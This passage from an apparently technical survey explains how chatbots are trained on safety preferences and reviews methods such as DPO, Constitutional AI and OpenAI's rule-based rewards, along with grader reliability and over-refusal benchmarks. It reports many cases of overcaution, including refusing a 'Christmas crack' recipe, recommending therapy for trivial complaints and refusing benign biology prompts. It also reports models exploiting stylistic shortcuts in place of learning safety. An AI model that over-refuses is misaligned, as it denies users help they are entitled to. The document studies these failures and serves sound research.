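|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

The gap in safety amounts to about two replies out of 200, so the two methods were effectively equal. SafeDPO needed no reward model, cost model or new replies during training. Annotators judged that both methods made the model much less helpful. GPT-4, however, rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all the methods. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 counts safety as part of helpfulness. If so, studies that rely on its ratings may miss a real loss of helpfulness.

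These results come from one dataset and from models with at most 13 billion parameters. Every method also learned from a fixed set of labels, so reward-model training lost an advantage it had in Dai and colleagues' original work, where annotators labelled replies from each new version of the model.

Experiments on DPO after a first round of imitation give a less encouraging picture. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in Arabic and answer benign ones, then continued with about 20,000 DPO pairs:

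| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after DPO | Benign prompts refused, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% |
| Llama | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% |
| Qwen 3B | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 92.4% → 89.4% | 18.6% → 13.8% |

The two refusal rates moved in the same direction in every model. DPO seems mostly to have changed how readily each model refuses in general, rather than making it better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Three of the four models refused fewer harmful requests after the extra safety training. Displacement could explain this drop, but the refusal rates alone can't confirm it.

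Very small datasets can also make a model refuse often. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, ran DPO on 465 safety pairs with five random seeds. On average, the resulting models refused 85% of toxic prompts, but also 41% of benign prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

Developers can repeat DPO on fresh samples by having the current policy write new replies and labelling them. This helps with replies that nobody had labelled before, but it doesn't prevent displacement, which occurred in Razin and colleagues' experiment even though the models had written the replies themselves immediately before training. As a model gets safer, both of its replies will more often be refusals. In Dai and colleagues' data, most pairs already had two safe replies by the third round. Repeating DPO on such pairs without filtering them may do more damage in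 the later rounds than in the first.

Training on refusals from elsewhere causes a different problem. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how Bilibili, a Chinese video company, compared two kinds of chosen replies for its small chatbot. It used either refusals written by people or refusals the chatbot wrote when instructed to refuse. In both cases the rejected reply was the chatbot's ordinary answer. The human refusals were so unlike the chatbot's own writing that training on them made it refuse too much and lose other skills. Training on its own refusals had neither effect. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also criticises safety pairs that ignore what a model would naturally write.

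Razin and colleagues had good results with refusals from other models, so unfamiliar wording isn't always harmful. But Bilibili's choice avoids both problems, at least for prompts the chatbot would otherwise answer. The chosen reply is one the model could plausibly write, and it differs from the rejected reply in the one respect that matters, whether the model refuses.

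## Letting models write the pairs and apply the rules

Bilibili's chatbot wrote the refusals it later trained on. Developers also have models write the rejected replies, pick the better reply in a pair, and check replies against written rules. People still set the rules but judge far fewer of the replies.

### Why developers moved the work to models

The simplest reason to use models instead of human annotators is cost. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, priced both options for a chatbot at the Chinese company Tencent. They collected nine replies to each prompt, which makes 36 pairs, and GPT-3.5 compared all 36 for ¥0.32. Having three people judge each pair cost ¥6.3 per pair. The researchers put this at about ¥150 per prompt, although 36 pairs at that price would come to ¥227. By either figure, human annotation cost several hundred times as much.

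Human labels also go out of date. If a developer decides to allow requests it used to refuse, its old pairs keep training the model to refuse them. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* gives this as a reason for relying less on human feedback. OpenAI had trained a reward model on outdated safety labels, and the resulting chatbot refused too much. Anthropic had a similar motive for *Constitutional AI* (2022), which was meant to let researchers change a model's objective without collecting new human labels each time.

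The third reason is that safety instructions can become too detailed for people to apply consistently. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which annotators ranked replies to users who had raised self-harm. Some annotators favoured replies with the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help a user in another country. OpenAI could add a rule about hotlines, but the instructions would get longer and the existing labels would still be wrong.

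Long instructions are a problem for models too. Mu and colleagues found that language models were more accurate when asked one narrow question, such as whether a reply contains an apology, than when asked to rate a reply against a whole policy.

### Choosing under a written principle

Anthropic trained the assistant in *Constitutional AI* without human labels for harm. In the first stage, a model wrote replies, criticised them and revised them, and Anthropic trained it on the revisions. In the second stage, the resulting model wrote two replies to each prompt, and a feedback model chose between them in place of a human annotator.

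The labelling step works like this:

1. The researchers put the conversation, a written principle and the two replies into one prompt, with the replies as options in a multiple-choice question.
2. They read off the probability that the feedback model gives to each option as its answer.
3. They rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. They use the result as the label for training a reward model.

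Suppose the options are the warning about cleaners and the one-line refusal, and the feedback model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, with the rest on other text. (These numbers, and those in the other cleaners examples below, are illustrative.) Rescaled to sum to 1, the two probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The reward model's loss on this pair is then lowest when it predicts 0.75 for the warning, which means scoring it about 1.1 higher than the refusal. If the label recorded only that the warning won, a wider gap would always lower the loss.

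*Constitutional AI* keeps some information that an ordinary preference pair omits, namely the feedback model's probability that one reply is better than the other. But that probability reflects the model's confidence, not how much is at stake. The model could assign 99% to a polite refusal over a rude one, and only 75% to a reply that might prevent a poisoning.

Anthropic wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. One instructs the model to pick the less harmful reply, choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Such a person would surely tell someone not to mix bleach with ammonia, so this wording favours the warning. Asking only which reply is less harmful would leave the same doubt that human annotators faced. Mu and colleagues object that general principles give the model wide discretion over what counts as harmful, while a company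 with a product needs precise rules about which requests to refuse and in what style.

Anthropic (2023) reported that the method produced models that were more helpful and more harmless than those trained with standard RLHF. They were also much less evasive and often explained why they objected to a request. Crowdworkers compared the finished models to produce these results, although people hadn't labelled the training data for harm.

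### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues wanted a model to apply rules as specific as those a developer would give to annotators. They started with two documents. The content policy sorts users' requests into categories. Their simplified version covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy then assigns each category one of three types of response:

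- **Hard refusal:** a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing more. This applies to requests such as advice on committing a crime.
- **Soft refusal:** an empathetic reply that acknowledges the user's emotional state but declines to give what they asked for. This applies to users who want to harm themselves.
- **Comply:** a full answer. This applies to ordinary requests and to borderline prompts, such as a request to classify a piece of hateful text or to write a story in which a character dies by suicide.

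The researchers broke these policies down into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply, for example that it contains a short apology, states an inability to comply, contains judgmental language, or gives a complete and accurate answer. Rules then rank the combinations of these propositions. If the prompt calls for a hard refusal, a brief, polite refusal ranks first, a judgmental one ranks lower, and a reply containing the forbidden material ranks last. If the model should comply, a helpful answer ranks first and a refusal is unacceptable.

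A grader model checks the propositions. Its prompt gives it a description of the policy and one proposition, and allows it to answer only yes or no. OpenAI uses the probability of "yes" as the score, so a doubtful case can get 0.6 instead of 1. Multiplying the relevant probabilities gives an estimate of how likely the reply is to fall into each rank. For the grader, OpenAI used a model trained only to be helpful, because it was more precise at labelling forbidden content.

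People still had to check the grader. The researchers labelled 518 replies themselves and rewrote the grader's prompts by hand until its answers matched theirs well. The largest grader was right 93.6% of the time, the next largest only 74.8% and the smallest 43.8%. When OpenAI trained chatbots with graders of different sizes, using a smaller grader had little effect on safety but caused more over-refusal, so a developer who saves money on the grader will probably get a chatbot that refuses more questions it should answer.

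The last step turns these probabilities into a reward:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Each p is one of the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons that include no unsafe requests. The grader supplies between 18 and 23 inputs, depending on the type of response, so this part of the reward is tiny compared with an ordinary reward model.

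OpenAI fitted the weights on replies that a model had written to order. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, the model wrote one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with the forbidden content. The correct ranking is known in advance because each reply was written to fit a particular place in it. Fitting then minimises this loss over all the pairs:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse reply − total reward of the better reply)

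The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. The table applies the method to the cleaners question, with weights of −2 for refusing, −1 for judgmental language and −7 for forbidden content:

| Reply | Helpfulness score | P(refuses) | P(judgmental) | P(forbidden content) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, warning | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.25 |
| B, refusal | −0.5 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −2.58 |
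| C, scolding refusal | −0.8 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.01 | −3.76 |
| D, helps make the gas | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −4.14 |

On helpfulness alone, D would beat A. With the rules applied, D comes last and A has a comfortable lead. But C leads D by only 0.38, so that pair still has a loss of 0.62, and further fitting would make the weight on forbidden content more negative.

Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough. If OpenAI decided that refusals should no longer include an apology, it could change the rule and refit the weights without asking annotators to relabel anything, though it would still have to retrain the chatbot.

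All of this assumes that the question about cleaners is labelled correctly. If an automatic classifier files it under criminal advice, the rules for hard refusals apply, and B gets the highest reward. Human labels matched the automatic ones on 85% of the prompts that the classifier had marked "comply" and 90% of those it had marked for a hard refusal. People had therefore chosen a different type of response for about one in ten of the prompts on which the rules rewarded a hard refusal. A very accurate grader doesn't help, because it will correctly detect a refusal and then reward it.

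### How the rules compared with human labels

OpenAI compared the rules with a careful version of human feedback. The annotators knew both policies and had spent several months labelling similar prompts. For each prompt, they generated four replies and rated them from 1 to 7. If the prompt called for a hard refusal, a perfect refusal got 7, a wordy or otherwise flawed one got less, and a reply with forbidden content got 1. They also copied or wrote an ideal reply. These labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data.

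The first chatbot trained this way got a perfect safety score but refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. The cause was the mix of replies in the training data, not the annotators' ratings. OpenAI had asked for varied replies but hadn't specified how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal as a bad example, and only a third of them did. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it scored an unnecessary refusal almost as high as a helpful answer.

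The researchers repaired the data by hand. For every safe prompt, they replaced one of the weaker replies with a refusal from a list of about 50. The published comparison uses the repaired data, so human feedback did considerably better there than it had on the first attempt.

Researchers on the team then judged replies from three chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written which:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe prompts answered | F1 |
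|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. For two scores x and y, it equals 2xy / (x + y), so a low score in one column lowers F1 more than it would lower an ordinary average.

The rules reduced over-refusal from about 15% of safe prompts to 3%, but they also let through some unsafe content, while the chatbot trained on human safety labels let through none. F1 treats these two failures as equally bad, so a chatbot with no safety training scores higher than the one trained on human labels, an odd ranking that few developers would use to choose between them.

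The difference in safety was somewhat larger in an automated test. OpenAI took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and had Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judge the replies. The classifier rated 14% of the helpfulness-only chatbot's replies unsafe, compared with 4.8% for the chatbot trained with rules and 1.2% for the one trained with human labels. A developer mainly worried about dangerous answers could reasonably prefer the human-label chatbot, even though it refuses more.

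The grader applies the rules to the replies that the chatbot writes during training, so the chatbot loses reward as soon as it starts refusing safe questions. Better labelling wouldn't easily provide this advantage, because a reward model learns about refusals from the examples in its data. Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels cut over-refusal by 16%, and adding them to the one trained on outdated labels cut it by 10% and made the chatbot safer.

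The method works best when someone can list the features of a good reply. Mu and colleagues admit that such a list would be harder to write for an essay, and suggest combining rules with human preferences in those cases. OpenAI said it had used rule-based rewards in its models since GPT-4, including GPT-4o mini. Lyu and Rahmani point out that OpenAI's later safe-completion training also depends on a prompted model to decide whether a reply satisfies a rule.

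### How developers manufacture pairs

OpenAI's model-written replies helped to fit about 20 weights. Other developers use such replies as full training data. Nvidia did this for Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model that it released in December 2025:

| Prompt | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe reply, written under instructions to decline appropriately | An unsafe reply, which a model gave either to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safety training) or to the plain request |
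| Safe | An ordinary answer that passed a safety classifier | An unnecessary refusal, written under instructions to refuse |

The way each reply was produced determines which one is preferred, so nobody compares the two. Nvidia had five open models write candidates, filtered out those that didn't fit their role, and picked one pair at random for each prompt. It then trained a reward model on a mix of these pairs and human comparisons of general quality.

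In the second row of the table, every safe prompt comes with a refusal marked as the worse reply, which addresses the problem that ruined OpenAI's first attempt. For the cleaners question, a pair like this would put A above B. The reward model learns more about borderline prompts from these pairs when more of the safe prompts look dangerous. A refusal to share a cake recipe is so obviously bad that the model learns little from it. The pairs also contain only clear contrasts, so the model can't learn from them which of two reasonable warnings is better.

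Tencent's researchers built pairs only from prompts that their chatbot had answered harmfully. They gave it 14,000 prompts from the BeaverTails data, removed replies that contained typical refusal words, and asked GPT-4 whether the remaining replies were harmful. This left about 1,000 prompts with a harmful reply. The chatbot then wrote a harmless version of each reply to pair with the original. Most of the 14,000 prompts would have been of little use because the chatbot already handled them safely.

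Li and colleagues at Bilibili blame unfamiliar wording for the over-refusal that followed training on human-written refusals, though they give no figures for it. Their example suggests another possible reason. When the question is how to create a harmful computer virus, the human writer apologises, declines to answer for now and invites another question. The chatbot says that it can't give steps for creating computer viruses. The human-written refusal would fit any question, so a model that learns to produce it may start using it on harmless questions too, whereas a refusal that names the virus is harder to reuse.

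In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues at Samsung (2026) went further and removed human labels from the whole loop. They used four small models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each model wrote several replies to adversarial prompts, and two automated evaluators scored the replies, one for safety and the other for helpfulness. The researchers built pairs from these scores and trained the model in stages of about 1,000 pairs, with a variant of DPO that uses both scores.

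On average, the resulting models were about 12% safer than models trained on some 70,000 human-labelled pairs from Peking University, and they remained about as helpful. They needed as little as one-eleventh of the data. But the researchers had first removed the models' existing safety training, so the gains are measured from an artificially low starting point. The automatically labelled Samsung pairs also contained the model's own replies to prompts that had exposed its weaknesses, while the human-labelled pairs contained other models' replies to a fixed set of prompts. The better results may therefore come more from the choice of replies than from the choice of labeller.

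### Why stronger models can write worse pairs

Having the best available model write the chosen replies seems sensible. If GPT-4o's answers are safer and better than a small chatbot's, the developer can mark GPT-4o's reply as chosen and the chatbot's as rejected, without paying for any comparisons.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested this on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They gave every model the same initial training, then ran DPO on pairs built in several ways from the same 10,000 prompts:

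- The model wrote all the replies, and a reward model picked the best and worst.
- GPT-4o, a larger open model or the original dataset's human-preferred reply supplied the chosen reply, and the model wrote the rejected one.
- Six or eleven different models wrote replies, and a reward model picked the best and worst from the pool.

The choice made almost no difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it made a large difference on safety. The researchers gave each model harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard test set, and counted how often it produced a reply that GPT-4o gave the highest harmfulness rating. Models trained entirely on their own replies were the safest. Those trained on a pool came next, and those trained on direct pairings with GPT-4o or another outside source were the least safe.

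The training loss suggests why. With GPT-4o's replies as the chosen ones, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. When the model had written both replies, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. A few steps are too few to learn what makes a reply dangerous, so the model had probably found something easier to learn. GPT-4o has a recognisable style, with characteristic phrases and layouts. If every chosen reply has that style and every rejected reply lacks it, a model can reduce the loss by writing a little more like GPT-4o, whether or not it gives out dangerous advice.

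With DPO, this shortcut can keep the model from learning about safety. Once differences in style have created a wide gap between the implicit rewards of the two replies, the pair provides almost no gradient for learning anything else.

Wang and colleagues checked this explanation by training a simple linear classifier to tell chosen replies from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs from the chatbot's replies very easily. Across all six models and seven ways of building pairs, how easily the classifier could separate the replies was also correlated with how often attacks succeeded. This doesn't prove that style was the cause, since safe and unsafe replies also differ in content. But developers can easily run the same test before training. If a very simple classifier can sort the replies almost perfectly, a model trained on the pairs may learn style rather than safety.

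However, the safety test measured only how often the models complied with harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would have got a perfect score. The general tests wouldn't have revealed this either, because they are mostly multiple-choice questions. We can't tell from these results whether training on a model's own replies also helps it answer the question about cleaners.

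The findings don't rule out every use of several models. Nvidia drew both the chosen and the rejected replies from the same five models, so knowing which model wrote a reply isn't enough to tell whether it was chosen. Nvidia also used the pairs to train a reward model, while Wang and colleagues tested only DPO. Still, Nvidia used one set of instructions to generate all its refusals on safe prompts and another for its refusals on harmful ones, and the reward model could learn to use differences in wording between the two groups of refusals as a shortcut.

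### A reproducible label and a correct one

When a model chooses between two replies, the developer usually sees only the choice and perhaps a short explanation, so it is hard to tell whether the model misread the question, missed something in a reply or applied the wrong standard. In October 2026, Lyu and Rahmani proposed recording each step of the decision so that someone can check it later.

Their method uses a language model only to describe the prompts and replies. Llama 3.3 70B assigns each prompt a topic and answers five yes/no questions about it, such as whether the user wants a set of steps or says they are studying the subject. It answers four more about each reply, including whether it is a refusal and whether it contains useful information. Eight fixed rules then turn the answers into one of five verdicts for each reply, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified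 refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The reply with the better verdict becomes the chosen one. If the verdicts are equal, or no rule applies to one of the replies, the pair gets no label.

Anyone with the completed forms can recompute every label without running the language model again. The researchers also used a logic solver to prove that no two rules can assign different verdicts to the same reply.

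The cleaners question shows how much still depends on the form. The table applies the eight rules to four ways of filling it in:

| How the model reads the question | Warning (A) | Refusal (B) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless topic | Helpful compliance | Unjustified refusal | A preferred |
| Chemistry; user wants steps | Harmful compliance | Justified refusal | B preferred |
| Chemistry; user is studying and doesn't want steps or a method | Helpful compliance | Unjustified refusal | A preferred |
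| Chemistry; none of these | No rule applies | No rule applies | None |

The last reading is arguably the most accurate, since the user gives no reason for asking and wants to know what to avoid, not how to make something. Under that reading, the pair drops out of the training data. If the model misclassifies the request as asking for steps, the rules mark the refusal as preferred, and recomputing the label gives the same wrong result every time.

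This mistake was common. Six people answered the same questions about 200 prompts, and the researchers compared the model's answers with the most common human answer. The model was right only 76% of the time about whether the user wanted steps, and in all 43 errors it said yes when people had said no. It was right 78% of the time about whether the user was studying the subject, and all but one of those errors were also false positives. Nobody checked its answers about the replies.

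For eight of the 200 prompts, the model didn't fill in the form. It refused, or offered support and suggested seeking professional help. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. Such replies can't be used as labels, and a developer who dropped these cases would lose over a third of those 22 prompts.

Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma 4 12B with DPO on their final 465 pairs. In 373 of the pairs, a helpful answer beat an unjustified refusal, and in 90 a justified refusal beat a harmful answer. Even so, the trained model refused 40.8% of benign look-alike prompts and 85.0% of toxic ones. The researchers didn't report how often Gemma refused before this training, so we can't tell whether the pairs made it better or worse. Five training runs with different random seeds gave nearly identical results, which again shows only that the result is repeatable.

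They also asked the same Llama model to judge the replies directly, without the form. The two methods disagreed on 93 of the 443 pairs where both had a preference, about one in five. Gemma refused 45.6% of the benign prompts after training on the direct judgements, compared with 40.5% after training on the rule-based labels for the same pairs. It refused toxic prompts at almost the same rate in both cases. The rules look better here, but the comparison favoured them because the pairs had been selected partly for having a clear winner under the rules.

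### How reliable grader models are

Asking a grader model the same question again can give false reassurance in the same way. Lyu and Rahmani cite Norman and colleagues (2026), who tested two graders in commercial use. Both gave nearly the same answers when asked again, with a reliability above 0.95, yet both had a severe position bias: their choice depended on which reply came first. Developers can reduce this bias by asking twice, with the replies in the opposite order the second time. Tencent's researchers averaged the scores from both orders, and Nvidia did much the same with its reward model.

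Swapping the order doesn't help if the grader lacks the knowledge to judge a reply. In Tencent's tests, GPT-3.5 agreed with human evaluators on 78% of pairs about open questions, but only 56% about mathematics and 48% about multiple-choice questions. It tended to score detailed, attractive answers higher even when they were wrong. After training on these labels, the chatbot won more comparisons against its earlier version, but the share of its replies that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. People liked the new style, but more of the answers were incorrect. Checking answers against a key before comparing them raised agreement on mathematics and multiple-choice questions to 80% or more, and satisfaction then rose by 2.08%.

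GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current models make far fewer mistakes in mathematics. But safety questions rarely have an answer key, and the replies that matter most are often unlike anything the grader has been tested on. Lyu and Rahmani also cite Schwinn and colleagues (2026), who found that graders can do little better than chance at recognising harmful replies produced by deliberate attacks on a model. A developer could therefore find that a grader agrees closely with people on ordinary prompts, then use it on attacks where its labels are little better than guesses.

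The wording of the rules is another source of error. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that small changes to a grader's rubric can shift its labels and, through them, the behaviour of the model trained on those labels. Human annotators also respond to changes in their instructions, but some will misread a bad rule, ignore it or complain about it, whereas a grader model applies the new wording to every pair in the dataset.

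## Why models learn to refuse too much

Even when annotators and grader models apply their rules correctly, a chatbot can learn to refuse harmless requests if the labels reward only the absence of harm. Suppose a reward model scores replies from 0 to 1 for harmlessness and ignores usefulness (the scores here and in later examples are illustrative). On the cleaners question, the warning (A) gets 0.95, because a few annotators worried about similar lists of ingredients, and the one-line refusal (B) gets 0.99. On a request for a burglary plan, the plan gets 0.05 and the same refusal gets 0.99.

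A single sentence therefore scores close to the maximum on both prompts, and would do so on nearly any other risky prompt. The policy can produce it without using any knowledge of chemistry or working out what the user wants. Once the policy gives this reply, a better one could raise the score by at most 0.01, which leaves almost no training signal for improvement.

The penalties for mistakes are also uneven. Answering the burglary request loses the policy 0.94, while refusing the cleaners question gains it 0.04. If the policy can't easily tell the two kinds of prompt apart, refusing both is the best strategy.

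### Anthropic's stock responses

Early in their 2022 work, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, the policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. That advice is useless to someone complaining about a late train, but it is harmless and sometimes right, so it easily beats an insult in a comparison.

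The researchers found that these policies had over-optimised for harmlessness, with scores in the upper tail of the comparison data, while helpfulness lagged. They expected such a model to be very hard to provoke into bad behaviour, but not very helpful. They reasoned that this happened because a model can score well on harmlessness by doing little more than recognising harmful requests and saying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful.

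Collecting more comparisons of very harmless replies wouldn't help if a refusal already counts as the least harmful reply. Bai and colleagues wanted the top rating to go instead to a reply that explains why the request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. They called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator".

The models never learned from this data what a good answer to a harmful request looked like after the first turn, because annotators had picked the more harmful reply at each turn. The later audit by Chehbouni and colleagues supports this explanation, since only about 12% of the preferred replies they read handled the request acceptably.

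### False refusals in Llama 2-Chat

Meta measured how over-refusal grew with the amount of safety data. It trained six versions of Llama 2-Chat on the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 samples, and varied the safety data from none to all of its roughly 100,000 samples. It then used a classifier to count false refusals, where the model refused a legitimate prompt because of irrelevant safety concerns. Refusals due to the model's limits, such as being unable to join a video call, didn't count.

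| Test prompts | Lowest false refusal rate | Highest false refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary helpfulness prompts | 0.006% (1 refusal) | 0.05% (8 refusals) |
| 210 borderline prompts | 15% | 27% |

As the amount of safety data increased, the model refused more of both the ordinary and the borderline prompts. Refusals of ordinary prompts remained negligible, but the model ended up refusing more than a quarter of the borderline ones. One prompt asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and the model refused because crack is an illegal drug. The refusal rate on borderline prompts was never below 15%, so the added safety data probably wasn't the only cause.

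Meta's average helpfulness score stayed flat throughout, because a test set of mostly ordinary prompts can't reveal a problem that is concentrated in borderline ones. The safety score could even make the problem look like progress. Meta published replies to the question "What does sex in a pan taste like?", which is about a dessert:

| Safety data used | What the model replied | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
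|---|---|---|---|
| None | Described a savoury Thai dish | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Half | Called the question inappropriate and offensive | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| All | Warned against sexual activity with a pan | 0.92 | 0.07 |

None of the three replies is correct, but the safety score rose as they became more absurd. The example shows that a safety reward model can score a misreading of a harmless question higher than an attempt to answer it. Meta chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the scores moved this way.

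Another training technique also made the model more cautious. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a prompt, collected the model's reply, and trained the model to give that reply without the instruction. This helped on prompts that the model had handled badly, but it made some good answers vague and turned others into refusals. Meta therefore used the technique only on adversarial prompts, and kept a new reply only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. That check does not catch replies that become more evasive.

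### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a chatbot prompts it should answer and counting the refusals. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts. OR-Bench, from 2024, is much larger and includes a hard subset of 1,319 prompts. FalseReject followed in 2025.

Early studies often detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared this method with a pair of judge models, counting a response as a refusal only if both judges agreed. Across 7,664 prompts of all kinds, phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Phrase matching undercounted Claude Opus 5's refusals (7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judges) because that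 model words them conversationally.

Even a correctly detected refusal doesn't show whether a reply is safe. A chatbot can decline a request and then supply the dangerous detail, or it can give only harmless general advice without refusing. A study that counts refusals as safe and all other replies as unsafe would misclassify both.

Jordan ran these tests in August 2026, with one reply to each prompt. The table gives the share of permitted prompts that each model refused:

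| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

XSTest is now too easy to separate these models, since 0.4% is a single prompt. The newer sets still produce plenty of refusals, most of which are probably not due to chance. When Jordan resubmitted each refused benign prompt four times, at most 15% of those with clear verdicts got both refusals and answers, although that share depends heavily on how one treats replies on which the judges disagreed.

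The figures for Opus 5 leave out prompts that a separate classifier blocked. On OR-Bench-Hard the classifier blocked another 17.4%, so a user would have been refused on almost 24% of the prompts. Changing the model's safety preferences wouldn't have prevented the classifier's blocks, which made up nearly three-quarters of those refusals.

Developers' own tests give much lower rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages, without the classifiers. It also reports how often each model avoided helping with harmful requests:

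| Model and setting | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 0% | 94.67% |
| Fable 5.1, on claude.ai | 0.34% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5, no system prompt | 0.09% | 96.34% |
| Opus 5, on claude.ai | 0.47% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5, no system prompt | 0.59% | 96.67% |
| Sonnet 5, on claude.ai | 1.54% | 99.20% |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Adding claude.ai's system prompt made every model safer but also slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, the rate of harmful replies fell by almost five percentage points, while the rate of over-refusals rose by a third of a point.

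Some failures on harmful requests show how hard it is to grade a careful answer. In one test, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose for a drug, then explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic says that many such replies discouraged drug use, but that its deliberately strict grading still flagged them for their procedural detail. Strict grading is reasonable for a test meant to find every possible failure, but if a developer used the same grades as a training reward, the model would learn to leave out advice that might prevent an injury. The same grading could also penalise reply A to the cleaners question.

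Biology produces some of the highest refusal rates. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models could screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37 of 100 benign sequences, Opus 4.8 refused 18, and Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 also refused more than half of the stand-ins for toxins, so they failed to help with a safety task. Classifiers may account for part of this, since Haiku 4.5 had no input-classifier blocks in Jordan's tests. Sonnet 5's 37% refusal rate is far above the 0.59% in Anthropic's table.

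*RefusalBench* (2026) found still higher rates on 12 benign biology research prompts, each asked five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 refused 42%. Refusal rates also depended on how the prompts were framed. On the full set, which was not limited to benign prompts, Amazon's Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the time in the baseline version and 87% in one reworded version. A single over-refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the prompts.

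### Changing the data and the instructions

Anthropic's larger share of helpfulness prompts only partly reduced over-refusal, and Meta's results suggest why. Llama 2-Chat was trained on nine helpfulness samples for every safety sample, and it almost never refused an ordinary question, but it still refused up to 27% of borderline ones. Ordinary requests, such as one for a banana bread recipe, don't teach a model how to handle harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one for a recipe for Christmas crack, a candy.

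Adding borderline prompts with the refusal marked as the rejected reply addresses over-refusal directly. Training then penalises refusals that it previously left unpenalised, so the model needs a better cue than an alarming word. The clearest evidence that these examples matter comes from OpenAI's chatbot trained on human safety labels, which refused every safe prompt until the researchers added more examples of bad refusals to the data.

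The benefit depends on which borderline prompts the developer includes. Pairs about cleaners and video games may not reduce refusals of a biologist's harmless questions. Developers also have to include enough harmful prompts, or the model may become more willing to answer everything, much as DPO moved both refusal rates in the same direction in the Arabic experiments.

Anthropic also changed the instruction for the evaluations in *Constitutional AI*, telling crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two replies if both were harmless. Under this rule, A beats B if the annotator considers A harmless. B and C are both evasive, so the rule does little to separate them, although C's scolding could count against it on other grounds. A refusal no longer wins automatically, and a thoughtful explanation can score higher on harmlessness.

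*Constitutional AI* doesn't isolate the effect this instruction would have as a training rule, because the crowdworkers were comparing finished models. The rule also has no effect when an annotator thinks the useful reply carries even a slight risk, which is common on borderline prompts.

### Judging the reply instead of the request

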